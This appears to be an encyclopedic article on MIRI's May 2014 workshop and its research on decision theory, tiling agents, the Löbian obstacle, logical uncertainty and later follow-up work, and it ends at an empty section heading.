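# MIRI's 2014 research workshop on decision theory and self-modifying agents, and the technical agenda that followed

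## The May 2014 workshop, its participants and the problems they worked on

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of artificial intelligence more capable than people. Between 2012 and 2016 it ran a series of small workshops, usually about a week long, in which mathematicians and computer scientists worked on open problems in the theory of such systems. The seventh, MIRI's only research workshop of 2014, ran from 3 to 11 May and had nine participants. Its announced subjects were decision theory, which asks how an agent should choose among its options, and "tiling agents", programs that can approve successors using the same kind of decision rule as themselves. At the end of 2014, two of the participants, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, published a technical agenda for the field.

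### MIRI and its workshops

In early 2014 MIRI was small and had only recently turned to research. It began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and for its first four years it consisted of one person, Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to its *2013 in Review*, MIRI put most of its effort into public outreach from 2006 until early 2013. It then decided to concentrate on the mathematics of "Friendly AI", its name for an AI that improves itself while keeping humane values. One reason, MIRI (2013) explained that April, was that a mathematician can work on a crisply stated problem without first agreeing that it matters to society. At the end of 2013 MIRI had five full-time staff, and only Yudkowsky was a researcher.

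Workshops were a cheap way for MIRI to find out who else could do this work. It expected most of them to cost about $5,000 each, and it preferred trying out different groups and formats to hiring people straight away. Between June and December 2013, it received 227 serious applications through its website and judged 60 promising, and 23 of those applicants attended a workshop that year. Each 2013 workshop opened with a day or two of tutorials on the problems. MIRI wanted to make progress on those problems, spread knowledge of them and find people it might hire. The 35 researchers who came in 2013 were almost all under 30, and 15 had doctorates.

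The series up to May 2014 ran as follows, with dates from MIRI's *Research Workshops*.

| Dates | Place | Participants | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11–18 November 2012 | Berkeley | 4 | A probabilistic logic in which a system can describe its own beliefs |
| 3–24 April 2013 | Berkeley | 12 | Many problems at once, among them cooperation between programs |
| 8–14 July 2013 | Berkeley | 8 | Self-modifying agents; probabilities for mathematical statements |
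| 7–13 September 2013 | Berkeley | 11 | Decision theory |
| 23–29 November 2013 | Oxford | 11 | Agents that reason about themselves; probabilities for mathematical statements |
| 14–20 December 2013 | Berkeley | 13 | The same subjects as in November |
| 3–11 May 2014 | Berkeley | 9 | Decision theory and tiling agents |

MIRI had planned to hold more than one research workshop in 2014. In a March talk, published as *One Medical expansion of MIRI*, its executive director, Luke Muehlhauser, told supporters to expect more workshops in several formats. In June, *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) still listed further research workshops among MIRI's tactics for the rest of the year. None took place. MIRI explained in its review of 2014 that it wanted to give its staff researchers more time to write up existing results and to put more effort into recruiting. It had started the year with several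 open problems and, by its own account, very few people available to work on them.

### Nine veterans

Everyone at the May workshop had attended at least one earlier workshop. In March, Muehlhauser described this as the workshop's experiment, reasoning that a group of veterans would need less time to catch up before reaching the unsolved problems. By June, MIRI had concluded that newcomers found it hard to contribute at its workshops and needed better tutorials and more time to think.

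The affiliations below are those that MIRI gave when it announced the workshop. The attendance lists for the earlier workshops supply the last column.

| Participant | Affiliation as announced | Earlier workshops |
|---|---|---|
| Mihály Bárász | Google | November 2012; April and November 2013 |
| Paul Christiano | UC Berkeley | November 2012; April, September and December 2013 |
| Benya Fallenstein | University of Bristol | April, July, November and December 2013 |
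| Marcello Herreshoff | Google | November 2012; April and July 2013 |
| Patrick LaVictoire | University of Wisconsin | April and September 2013 |
| Nate Soares | Google | December 2013 |
| Nisan Stiennon | Stanford | September and December 2013 |
| Qiaochu Yuan | UC Berkeley | April and July 2013 |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | MIRI | All six |

Two of these affiliations were out of date when the workshop began. Fallenstein and Soares had joined MIRI's staff in April 2014, so three of the nine were MIRI employees. MIRI had first noticed both of them through the workshops. Soares had worked through much of MIRI's list of recommended mathematics courses in time for the December 2013 meeting. He was already writing several papers with Fallenstein when MIRI (2014) announced the two appointments in March. LaVictoire, who is listed under the company Quixey instead of Wisconsin in MIRI's later list, joined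 the staff in March 2015.

All four people from the original 2012 workshop came back. Of the May participants, only Christiano, LaVictoire, Stiennon and Yudkowsky had been at the decision theory workshop of September 2013. Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT), attended in September but not in May. Under UDT, an agent follows the policy that looks best before it takes its observations into account. The September group had made some progress on formalising it.

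### The problems

Soares and Fallenstein's later technical agenda, published as *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, has separate sections on decision theory, logical uncertainty and Vingean reflection. Tiling is part of Vingean reflection. Logical uncertainty was not among the subjects announced for the May workshop, although the two preceding workshops had spent time on it. The three problems overlap, and the work of 2014 is hard to follow without understanding all of them.

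Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. For example, a ball dropped into a closed box of ramps, levers and gears comes out on the left or the right. An observer who does not know which machine is inside has ordinary uncertainty. Probability theory works well for this, because the observer can assign a probability to each possible machine and add up the probabilities of those that send the ball left. If the box is then opened, the observer can see every part, and the parts together determine where the ball will go. But the mechanism is too complicated to trace by eye, so the observer still does not know which side the ball will come out on, and could still sensibly bet on either.

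Standard probability theory does not allow for that bet because it assumes logical omniscience, meaning that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. If the known facts imply "left", the reasoner must assign "left" probability 1. Real reasoners have limited time, and they are in the observer's position whenever they know a program's code but have not run it. They would need a logical prior, which is an initial assignment of probabilities to the sentences of a formal language, and a way to refine it as proofs and evidence come in.

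A standard example in decision theory is the prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose both players are the same deterministic program, running on the same input in separate rooms. Causal decision theory, one of the standard accounts, evaluates an action by what it causes. The program's move has no causal effect on the other room, and defecting gets it one more point whatever the copy does. A program that follows causal decision theory therefore defects, as does its copy, and each gets 1. But the two moves are certain to match, so a program that treated its choice as settling both would cooperate and get 2.

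A defender of causal decision theory can reply that defecting is still rational and that the situation happens to reward irrational players. That reply is not much help to someone designing the program, who can choose either kind of player and will see one of them score higher. The alternative also has a difficulty. To compare the two moves, the program has to evaluate what would happen if it cooperated and if it defected. Its code already determines which it will do, so one of these suppositions contradicts the facts about the code, and in ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction. Researchers use the term "logical counterfactual" for the supposition that a fixed algorithm outputs something other than what it does output. Making sense of these suppositions was an open problem in 2014.

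Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent smarter than oneself, whose exact actions one therefore cannot work out in advance. It is named after Vernor Vinge, a novelist and mathematician who wrote about the difficulty of writing characters smarter than their author. A program deciding whether to hand its job to a new version that plans further ahead cannot check each of the new version's future actions, because if it could work them all out, it would not need the new version. It can approve the new version only on general grounds. An agent "tiles" when the successor it approves uses the same kind of decision rule. Yudkowsky's *Tiling agents theory* explains that the term comes from the picture of identical tiles repeating across a plane.

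One way to get general grounds for trusting a successor is to build programs that take an action only after proving it safe. The original program then needs to establish only that whatever its successor proves is true. Löb's theorem makes this difficult if the two programs use the same proof system.

The theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is about formal systems strong enough to express facts about their own proofs. If such a system is consistent and proves "if P is provable in this system, then P", it also proves P.

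This is surprising because the premise looks harmless. Anyone who trusts a proof system believes, for every statement P, that if the system proves P then P is true. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove this claim about itself only for statements that it can prove anyway. If P is "0 = 1", the claim amounts to "this system never proves 0 = 1", which means that the system is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, is therefore a special case.

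The proof turns on a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P".

1. From a proof of L, the system could obtain a proof that L is provable, and the two together would yield P. The system can formalise this argument, so it proves "if L is provable, then P is provable".
2. The theorem's premise supplies "if P is provable, then P". Joining this to the first step gives "if L is provable, then P".
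3. That last sentence is L. The system has now proved L, it can verify that L is provable, and P follows.

Because of the theorem, a program evaluating an equally strong successor cannot prove in general that whatever the successor proves is true, so the general argument that seemed to be enough fails. This difficulty is the Löbian obstacle, and it depends on the agents' reliance on proof. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong, who attended two of the 2013 workshops, with pointing out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong did not show that such agents tile. Demski and colleagues sketched some basic tiling results for agents using several versions of UDT, which suggests how closely the two subjects of the May workshop are connected.

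### What the workshop produced in writing

The way MIRI published results makes it hard to say how much any one workshop achieved. After the December 2013 workshop it published seven quick write-ups, three by Fallenstein and one each by Yudkowsky, Soares, Stiennon and Jeremy Hahn. Some of the results built on the July and November workshops, and on work that Christiano, Fallenstein and others had done in between. Fallenstein also wrote a post explaining the results, and another participant, the mathematician John Baez, wrote two posts about the workshop. Other results took much longer to appear. MIRI released Will Sawin and Abram Demski's report on a result from the July 2013 workshop on 16 December 2014, seventeen months after the workshop (MIRI 2014).

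There is little record of the May 2014 workshop. MIRI's page on the series links only to a "first" report, Fallenstein and Stiennon's *Loudness*. In its *New report* (2014) of 30 May, MIRI mentioned that others were in progress. Yudkowsky's *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers* followed within a week, and MIRI described it in its *New report* (2014) of 6 June as a summary of "some work done" at the workshop. MIRI does not appear to have credited a third report to the workshop, and no participant appears to have published an account of the nine-day event. Soares's *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (2014), on one of the announced subjects, is dated May 2014, but Soares did not connect it with the workshop, and MIRI released it only in December.

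In *Loudness*, Fallenstein and Stiennon (2014) asked how a very capable AI should act when it is unsure what it ought to want, a separate question from tiling and the copy problem. Suppose its instructions amount to "do what we would have decided if we were smarter and had thought for longer". The AI will have several hypotheses about what we would have decided, and it may seem that the AI should weight each by its probability and maximise expected utility.

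Preferences do not fix the scale of a utility function. If an agent's preferences satisfy the axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, a set of consistency conditions on choices between gambles, then some utility function represents them, but halving every number in that function gives another that represents the same preferences. This makes no difference when the AI has a single hypothesis about what it should do, but it can change the decision when there are two. Suppose the AI gives 60 per cent to the hypothesis that it should make paperclips and 40 per cent to the hypothesis that it should make staples, and that each utility function runs from 0 to 1. A plan that is ideal for paperclips and worthless for staples scores 0.6, the opposite plan scores 0.4, and the AI makes paperclips. If the paperclip function is halved, the scores become 0.3 and 0.4, and the AI makes staples, although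 neither its beliefs nor either set of preferences has changed.

Fallenstein and Stiennon showed that the probability and the scale always act together. Stretch or shrink every utility function so that it runs from 0 to 1, and write scale(m) for the distance between the highest and lowest values that hypothesis m had originally. Maximising the original expected utility is then the same as maximising the expectation of the rescaled functions, with each hypothesis weighted by its "loudness":

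L(m) = P(m) · scale(m) / Σ P(m′) · scale(m′)

The sum runs over all the hypotheses. In the example, halving the paperclip function lowers its loudness from 0.6 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and raises the loudness of staples to about 0.57. The loudnesses add up to 1, as probabilities do, but they do not measure how strongly the AI believes anything. They also do not change the probabilities of the possible worlds given a particular hypothesis.

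This simplifies the problem but doesn't solve it, because somebody still has to choose the loudnesses. Fallenstein and Stiennon considered the objection that the two ingredients should be kept separate, since people have intuitions about probabilities. They answered that people have much less intuition about whether one morality's preferences are "stronger" than another's. The philosopher William MacAskill had argued that such comparisons often do have some basis. Fallenstein and Stiennon doubted that they always do, and thought the case was even weaker for an AI trying to learn another agent's preferences from its behaviour. Nothing in that behaviour would show that the agent wants things twice as much under one hypothesis as under another.

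They also noted the resemblance to an old problem in economics and political theory, how to combine the preferences of different members of a society. In their view, the two problems differ because an uncertain AI can look for more information, for example by asking people questions, whereas no information would reveal which members of a divided society are "right".

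## Whether a self-modifying agent can trust its successor

The clearest account of this problem from 2014 is a conference paper, *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), which did not come out of the May workshop. MIRI announced it in *New paper* (2014) on 6 May, the workshop's fourth day, and AGI-14, a conference on artificial general intelligence, had accepted it by 14 May. Fallenstein and Soares wanted a model in which the agent is part of the world it acts on. Most formal models put the agent outside its environment. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, for example, is built on the assumption that its future versions will maximise expected utility. An agent inside the world has to treat its future self as another object in the environment and work out how that object will behave.

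### An agent that acts only on proofs

The agent in the paper has a fallback policy, which gives a default action, such as doing nothing, for every observation. It also has a "suggester", a clever program that nobody fully trusts. The suggester proposes another action, with a formal proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. A verifier checks the proof. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and the default otherwise. Anyone who believes that the proof system proves only true things can conclude that this agent will do at least as well as its fallback policy, however faulty the suggester is.

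This agent treats rewriting its own code like any other action, so the same rule applies. Even leaving the code alone counts as choosing a successor, one identical to the parent. Suppose the suggester proposes installing a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, fallback policy and proof system. Call the parent's proof system T and the successor's T′. The parent needs a proof in T that installing the successor is at least as good as the parent's default action.

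1. The successor's code shows that it will take an action only if that action is its default or T′ proves that the action is at least as good as its default.
2. Whatever T′ proves is true.
3. So the successor will do at least as well as its fallback policy, whatever it observes.
4. The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the parent's default action.
5. So installing the successor is at least as good as the parent's default action.

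The parent can establish step 1 by reading code and step 4 by knowing the environment. Step 2 fails if T and T′ are the same system. The parent needs step 2 only for statements such as "this action is at least as good as the default". But by Löb's theorem, T can prove step 2 for those statements only if it already proves the statements themselves. T would therefore have to prove that every possible action is at least as good as the successor's default, which would make that default the worst of all policies.

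An agent that reasons with ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, therefore cannot use this argument to approve even an exact copy of itself. This is the Löbian obstacle, which Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013. The result is awkward because a human designer would rely on much the same argument when deciding to build the parent.

### The procrastination paradox

Adding step 2 as an axiom would let the agent rely on any future version with the same proof system, but it would also make that system inconsistent. The system would prove its own consistency, which by Gödel's second theorem a consistent system of this kind cannot do.

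Fallenstein and Soares also gave an example, the procrastination paradox, in which this kind of trust goes wrong for reasons that do not depend on the details of formal proof. An agent wants to press a certain button at some point and does not care when. At each step it can press the button or do nothing, and doing nothing leaves it in exactly the same situation at the next step. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have a proof that some later version will, so waiting is fine. Every later version reasons the same way, and none of them ever presses the button.

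If pressing the button is the default action, an agent that uses plain ZFC presses it, because it cannot prove that waiting is safe. The Löbian obstacle prevents harmless rewrites, but here it also stops the agent from putting off its job forever. A good solution has to allow harmless rewrites and still prevent endless delay. Replacing proofs with probabilities does not guarantee this. The probabilistic logic from MIRI's November 2012 workshop was partly an attempt to avoid the obstacle, and Fallenstein showed in a short 2014 note that almost the same paradox arises in it.

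One of the two partial solutions that already existed uses a hierarchy of proof systems. The lowest is ZFC, and each higher system adds the axiom that whatever the system below it proves is true. An agent that starts seven systems above ZFC can prove that the system just below its own is sound, so it can approve a successor that uses that system. But each rewrite moves the agent down one system, so after seven rewrites it is at ZFC and can approve no more successors.

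Fallenstein had found a more promising construction in 2013, an infinite sequence of sound systems in which each can prove that the next is right about a limited class of statements. Each statement in the class says that some computable check succeeds at every time, such as "up to time t, the AI does not destroy the world" for every t. The claim that someone will eventually press a button is not in the class, since no finite period of waiting could refute it. Because the sequence is infinite, an agent can keep rewriting itself indefinitely. Fallenstein and Soares brought expected utility into this class by discounting later rewards. Rewards after any given date can then add only a limited, computable amount, so comparing two plans becomes an infinite series of finite checks. The agent must still change its proof system at every rewrite, and Fallenstein and Soares left a fully satisfying solution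 as an open problem.

The obstacle also affects an earlier design, Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that rewriting is better than not rewriting. The machine cannot prove that a successor with the same proof system is sound. It also cannot prove that any rewrite would be better than carrying on unchanged, because it cannot prove that its own proof system is consistent. If the system were inconsistent, the unchanged machine might approve anything, and by luck that could be the best possible policy.

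Fallenstein and Soares gave two reasons the problem could matter even if no real AI decides what to do by formal proof. They agreed that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they expected a self-improving system to use it on its successors' source code, where it would want very high confidence. They also pointed to the probabilistic version of the paradox as evidence that the difficulty extends beyond proofs.

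### The workshop's report: agents that maximise expected utility

The workshop's report on tiling, Yudkowsky's *Distributions allowing tiling of staged subjective EU maximizers*, is about agents that do not rely on proofs. It is dated 11 May 2014, the last day of the workshop, and was revised on 31 May. An expected utility (EU) maximizer picks the action with the highest probability-weighted value, and "subjective" means that the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs. In the set-up that MIRI summarised, such an agent makes a series of choices in stages and replaces itself with a successor at each stage. The participants wanted conditions under which the agent would choose another staged expected utility maximizer as its successor.

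An agent that wants as much utility as possible may need special conditions to trust its successor, even if the successor has the same goal. When the participants analysed one candidate condition, they encountered the optimizer's curse, which means that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased.

Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) illustrates the curse with an example from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Three options are all truly worth 0, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Although each estimate is right on average, the highest of the three averages about 0.85, because it is the one with the most optimistic error. With thirty options, the highest estimate averages about 2.

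The errors do no harm in that example because all the options are equally good. But if there is a fourth option that is certain to be worth 0.5, the agent takes it only when all three of the other estimates are below 0.5, which happens about a third of the time. Otherwise it takes an option worth 0, so it averages about 0.17. A successor that ignored the noisy estimates would get 0.5 every time. A parent that knew how noisy the estimates would be would therefore not want its successor simply to maximise them. The participants likewise concluded from the curse that "maximization at each stage was not actually optimal".

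The decision theorists James Smith and Robert Winkler set out a standard remedy in 2006. Before choosing, the agent combines each estimate with a prior expectation, which lowers high estimates, especially unreliable ones. It can then safely choose the option with the highest corrected estimate. But the agent has to know how reliable the estimates are, which may be hard for a parent to judge if its successor is smarter than it is.

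To avoid the curse, the participants constructed a function, η, that "should allow" expected utility maximizers to tile. They called the function "extremely artificial" and were still looking for the necessary and sufficient condition. Their construction is some evidence that such agents can tile, but not that a realistic agent's beliefs would allow it.

### Building a successor in a causal graph

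Soares's *Tiling agents in causal graphs* returns to agents that act on proofs. A causal graph is a diagram of variables, with arrows running from causes to effects. The agent is one node. It receives an observation from an earlier node, and its action affects later ones. It builds a successor if its action turns one of those later nodes into another agent. Soares used the same suggester, verifier and fallback policy as in the conference paper. He identified four conditions and showed that proving them all is enough for the parent to approve a similar successor.

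| What the parent must prove | What it needs for the proof |
|---|---|
| The successor acts only on its fallback policy or on a proof that another action is at least as good | The successor's code |
| The successor's fallback policy is at least as good as the parent's | Knowledge of the environment |
| Whatever the successor's proof system proves is true | A stronger proof system than the successor's |
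| The parent's action is certain to produce the intended successor | Knowledge of the environment |

The last requirement is very strong, because a cosmic ray, an equipment failure or another agent could interfere with the programming. Soares therefore replaced the second and fourth requirements with a single inequality:

P(failure) · U(failure) + P(success) · U(successor's fallback) ≥ U(parent's fallback)

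Each U here is an expected utility. Suppose the parent's fallback is worth 10, the successor's fallback is worth 12 and a failed attempt is worth 0. The parent can then go ahead if the chance of success is at least five in six. The successor may do much better than its fallback, but the parent does not have to predict how much better.

Soares noted that, with a few definitions, the proof becomes the one in the conference paper, which already allowed for such failures. The report added a simpler list of conditions and a worked example using Botworld, a simulated grid world by Soares and Fallenstein in which robots can build and program other robots. An agent that knows the rules of Botworld well enough can prove that its chosen program will run in the new robot.

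The third requirement is step 2 of the earlier argument, so the Löbian obstacle still applies to it, and each successor needs a weaker proof system than its parent's. The report therefore shows that uncertainty about building the successor is manageable, but not how an agent could keep the same standard of proof through any number of rewrites.

### Later answers

The most direct later answer to the workshop's question is *Understanding Trust*, from March 2025. Demski and colleagues treat an agent as a series of moments, each with one decision to make. One moment trusts another if it would not prefer to modify the other, given the chance. As far as they knew, nobody had published a tiling theorem for UDT, although UDT seems well suited to one. A UDT agent already does what it would have wanted to commit itself to, so it should have little reason to restrict its own future choices.

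An agent using UDT 1.1, the later of Wei Dai's two versions, compares whole policies and picks the best. Demski and colleagues assume that the situation is "fair", meaning that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour, including any behaviour that its self-modifications cause. For every policy with self-modification, there is then one without it that behaves the same way and does equally well, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. The proof takes a few lines, and they found the result "not very satisfying". A UDT 1.1 agent settles everything in one calculation and has no later decision to trust, but a realistic agent has to think again when it meets a new situation.

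A UDT 1.0 agent chooses its response to one observation at a time and may be unsure how it responds to others, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. In one example, someone asks the agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of doing so, tells it that this is the second try and asks again. The agent wins $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for pressing one of each. If it believes its other choice is probably red, it will press red, and it can end up with $5. It would do better to rewrite itself as a UDT 1.1 agent.

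The main theorem therefore assumes that coordination failures of this kind do not occur. It also assumes that a self-modification can change the agent's response to only one other observation, and that forcing a response is worth exactly as much as giving the same response freely. The agent knows what rule its other choices follow, though not what they will be. It expects the choice it makes by that rule to do at least as well as the best combination of actions it could specify directly. Under these assumptions, the agent has nothing to gain by forcing the other response, because it expects to do as well by leaving the choice open. The theorem is an example of Vingean reflection, because the agent approves of its later decisions without working them out.

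The authors considered the last assumption, "Faith in Joint Argmax", rather strong. They compared it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. The optimizer's curse is another reason to doubt it. An agent that expects its later estimates to be noisy should also expect its later choices to fall short of the highest estimate. The 2025 theorem thus largely assumes away the difficulty that caused the workshop's candidate condition to fail in 2014.

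Demski and colleagues say the remaining problem is mostly logical uncertainty. They would like a theorem for agents that reason by logical induction, a method MIRI researchers published in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements and improving them over time. The early probabilities can be almost anything, which is a serious problem for UDT because it judges every action by the agent's initial beliefs.

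There has been some progress since. In *Understanding Trust*, only a special class of actions modified the agent, and they always worked. A second paper by Demski, *Communication & Trust*, instead gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski's *Understanding Trust: Project Update* (2026) describes the change as "an incremental improvement". A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience* (2026), weakens Faith in Joint Argmax by allowing the agent to be wrong about its other choice by some amount. The agent's preference for modifying itself is then at most that amount, and the average error shrinks to zero for an agent that learns over many rounds. The result still covers only modifications that change a single response, and it requires either further assumptions about how the agent's choices interact or a commitment to keep exploring.

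Researchers studying self-improving AI more broadly still run into limits on what a system can check. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats the Löbian obstacle as a formal limit on self-improving language models and accepts approximate, time-limited trust in successors. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved that an automatic gate that must accept or reject every proposed update to a program cannot accept all and only the real improvements. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then performs badly if the gate accepts it and well if the gate rejects it.

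An agent that insists on proofs will reject some good updates. Moser and colleagues also showed that a gate can be fully reliable if it only has to judge performance within a fixed running time, on a finite list of proposals. But they constructed a series of updates that each raise this limited score while lowering the true one.

Few people have worked on tiling itself. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski knew of nobody else from the earlier work who was still pursuing it. Demski had also lost interest in the Löbian approach, and thought proving properties of the whole system was a better aim than proving every action safe. By 2026, Demski had made perfecting decision theory a lower priority than a question closer to what happens in AI companies, according to *Abram Demski*, a page from the research mentoring programme MATS. The question is when one logical inductor should trust another,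 where one represents human scientific progress and the other represents AI progress.

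## The year's reports on logical uncertainty and decision theory

MIRI's announcements of its 2014 reports on logical uncertainty and decision theory do not credit any of them to the May workshop. Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved their theorem at the July 2013 workshop, and a paper on cooperation between programs came from the April 2013 workshop. Paul Christiano, then a Berkeley student and a MIRI research associate, released "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics" in June 2014. He had attended the May workshop, so its discussions may have influenced the report, but MIRI named no workshop when it announced it. MIRI also named no workshop in October when it announced a report by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, another research associate, who did not attend the May workshop and whose report has no acknowledgements.

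### The 90 per cent problem

The December 2013 workshop left a specific failure unrepaired. Hahn's *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics* describes four properties that the participants wanted in a logical prior. First, a program should be able to compute the prior and quickly update it when the reasoner accepts a new axiom. Second, as the reasoner considers more sentences, the probabilities should converge to limits that do not depend on the order of the sentences. Third, a sentence ℓ symbols long should get a probability of at least 2^−ℓ unless logic rules it out, so that the reasoner does not neglect something that might be true. Fourth, a reasoner who learns that 90 per cent of a family of statements are true should assign a probability of about 0.9 to any particular one, unless it has a logical reason not to. Most of the discussion was about this last property.

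The best candidate at the time was a prior that Demski had proposed in 2012. It comes from a random process:

1. Pick a sentence at random, with shorter sentences more likely (the chance is proportional to 2^−length), and declare it true.
2. Pick another in the same way, skipping any sentence that contradicts the earlier choices or already follows from them.
3. Continue until there are no sentences left to choose.

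The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that this process makes it true. Christiano noticed that the result lacks the fourth property.

To see why, suppose the process starts with the information that exactly nine of ten unrelated statements are true. It in effect tosses a fair coin for the first statement it reaches, so that statement gets a probability of 0.5. The second gets 0.75, because it can be false only if the first was true, and the third gets 0.875. The average over all ten is 0.9, as it should be, but the process tends to reach short statements first, so they tend to get the lowest probabilities.

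Hahn's example had 10^100 statements, of which exactly 90 per cent are true. The process tosses coins for about the first 2 × 10^99 statements it reaches, which uses up its quota of false statements, so it has to make the rest true. The simplest statements therefore get a probability of about 0.5, as does a statement about an enormous number if a short formula describes that number. People are most likely to ask about these statements, since a typical number of that size takes a hundred digits to write down. Demski's prior could learn from examples that 90 per cent of a family of statements are true, but it misapplied that knowledge to individual statements.

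Hahn thought the most promising repair was to change what the reasoner learns. It would learn that a statement drawn at random from the family, with shorter ones more likely to be drawn, is true with probability 90 per cent, rather than that 90 per cent of the statements are true. The formal language cannot express the probability of drawing each statement, so someone would have to extend it. Christiano suggested choosing the probability assignment that maximises a quantity similar to entropy, which is roughly the least committed assignment that logic allows. Hahn did not regard any of these ideas as a complete proposal.

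### Christiano's bounded reasoner

Christiano's June report addressed the more general question of how a reasoner with limited time can assign probabilities to mathematical statements and update them. In the standard approach, which Soares and Fallenstein summarise in the agenda, the reasoner has a probability distribution over complete, consistent theories, each of which settles every sentence as true or false. That reasoner is logically omniscient, so it cannot be unsure about a distant digit of π. According to the abstract MIRI published, the main technical difficulty was relaxing logical consistency while still drawing useful inferences and learning correctly from evidence.

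One way to relax it is to enforce consistency only among the sentences the reasoner has in mind. Hahn's note, which describes joint work with Christiano, has a simple version. The reasoner keeps a finite list of sentences, and its probabilities must obey three rules:

- A trivially true sentence has probability 1.
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B), if all three sentences are on the list.
- Two sentences have the same probability if the list contains every sentence needed to prove them equivalent.

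Suppose the reasoner knows the code of a program that will print 7 after a billion steps. A proof that it prints 7 might have to trace all those steps, and most of them are not on the list, so the reasoner may give "it prints 7" a probability of 0.1. But a few lines are enough to prove that "it prints 7" contradicts "it prints an even number", and once those lines are on the list, the two probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Soares and Fallenstein describe the reasoner's options as "impossible possibilities", meaning assignments of truth values that look consistent so far. The reasoner discards any in which a contradiction appears.

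Christiano also used the framework to explain how physical observations can be evidence about abstract mathematics. A mathematical theory can act as hidden structure that constrains what people observe. For example, someone who watches a reliable calculator learns arithmetical facts without proving them.

The consistency rules still permit many assignments, so the reasoner needs a prior to choose among them. Soares and Fallenstein judged neither Demski's prior nor Christiano's fully satisfactory, partly because it was unclear which properties a logical prior should have and which it could have. Christiano had also put off the question of how such a reasoner should think about truth and its own beliefs, the subject of the November 2012 workshop. In January 2015 MIRI still held that there was no satisfactory theory of logical uncertainty.

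### What no computable prior can do

Sawin and Demski's theorem is about which properties are possible together. It concerns two kinds of sentence.

A Π1 sentence states that every number passes some test a computer can carry out. "Every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes" is an example. One counterexample would refute it. The statements that Fallenstein's 2013 sequence of proof systems could handle are also Π1.

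A Π2 sentence states that for every number there is another number such that the pair passes a computable test. "For every number n, there are two primes larger than n that differ by 2" is an example. Checking cases can't refute it, because a search that hasn't found the next pair of primes may still find it later.

It seems reasonable that as a reasoner checks more cases of a true Π1 sentence, the probability it assigns to the sentence should approach 1. In the abstract that MIRI released in December 2014, Sawin and Demski reported that any computable method that has this property and meets some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π2 sentences.

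A self-referential sentence shows why. Suppose a program revises its probabilities every day, these probabilities approach coherent limits, and the probability of every true Π1 sentence approaches 1. Let G be the sentence "for every day, there is a later day on which the program gives G a probability below 1 per cent". G is a Π2 sentence, because anyone can compute the probability the program gives G on any given day.

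1. Suppose G is false. Then there is some day, N, after which the program always gives G at least 1 per cent.
2. "After day N, the program always gives G at least 1 per cent" is then a true Π1 sentence, so its probability approaches 1.
3. That sentence contradicts G, so the probability of G approaches 0. But this is impossible if it never again falls below 1 per cent.
4. So G is true, and its probability keeps returning below 1 per cent. Since it approaches a limit, the limit is at most 1 per cent.

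The same argument works for any threshold above zero. More computing time would not help, because the argument is about the program's probabilities in the limit.

The theorem rules out some attractive priors. Soares and Fallenstein cite it as showing that no program can approximate a prior that Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined in 2013. A designer can avoid disbelieving true Π2 sentences by giving up certainty about some true Π1 sentences. The third property on the December 2013 list already requires giving up that certainty. If the axioms cannot prove a true Π1 sentence, they cannot refute its negation, so the negation keeps a probability of at least 2^−length and the sentence itself cannot reach 1.

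The 90 per cent problem remained open until 2016. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* announced separate solutions for noticing logical relations and for noticing frequencies. With the first, a reasoner can learn that certain claims exclude each other before it can prove that they do. With the second, it can assign a claim a probability of 90 per cent because 90 per cent of similar claims have been true. The two methods were very different, and neither seemed to help with the other's task.

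Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Soares and two others published later that year, did both. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) explained it in terms of betting. A fully coherent reasoner never accepts bets that are certain to lose it money, which is too much to ask of a reasoner that cannot see every consequence of its beliefs. A logical inductor only has to ensure that no efficiently computable betting strategy can win unlimited money from it while risking a limited amount. If the inductor kept giving the wrong odds on distant digits of π, a simple strategy could keep winning money from it, so it eventually gives each possible value a probability of about one in ten.

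The algorithm combines all the efficient betting strategies into one and finds probabilities at which the combined strategy would not bet. It can give high probabilities to true statements long before anyone proves them. But nobody can direct it to look for evidence about a particular claim, a limitation commenters discussed under Yuan's post. Because the algorithm is computable, Sawin and Demski's theorem still applies to it.

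### Choosing between $5 and $10

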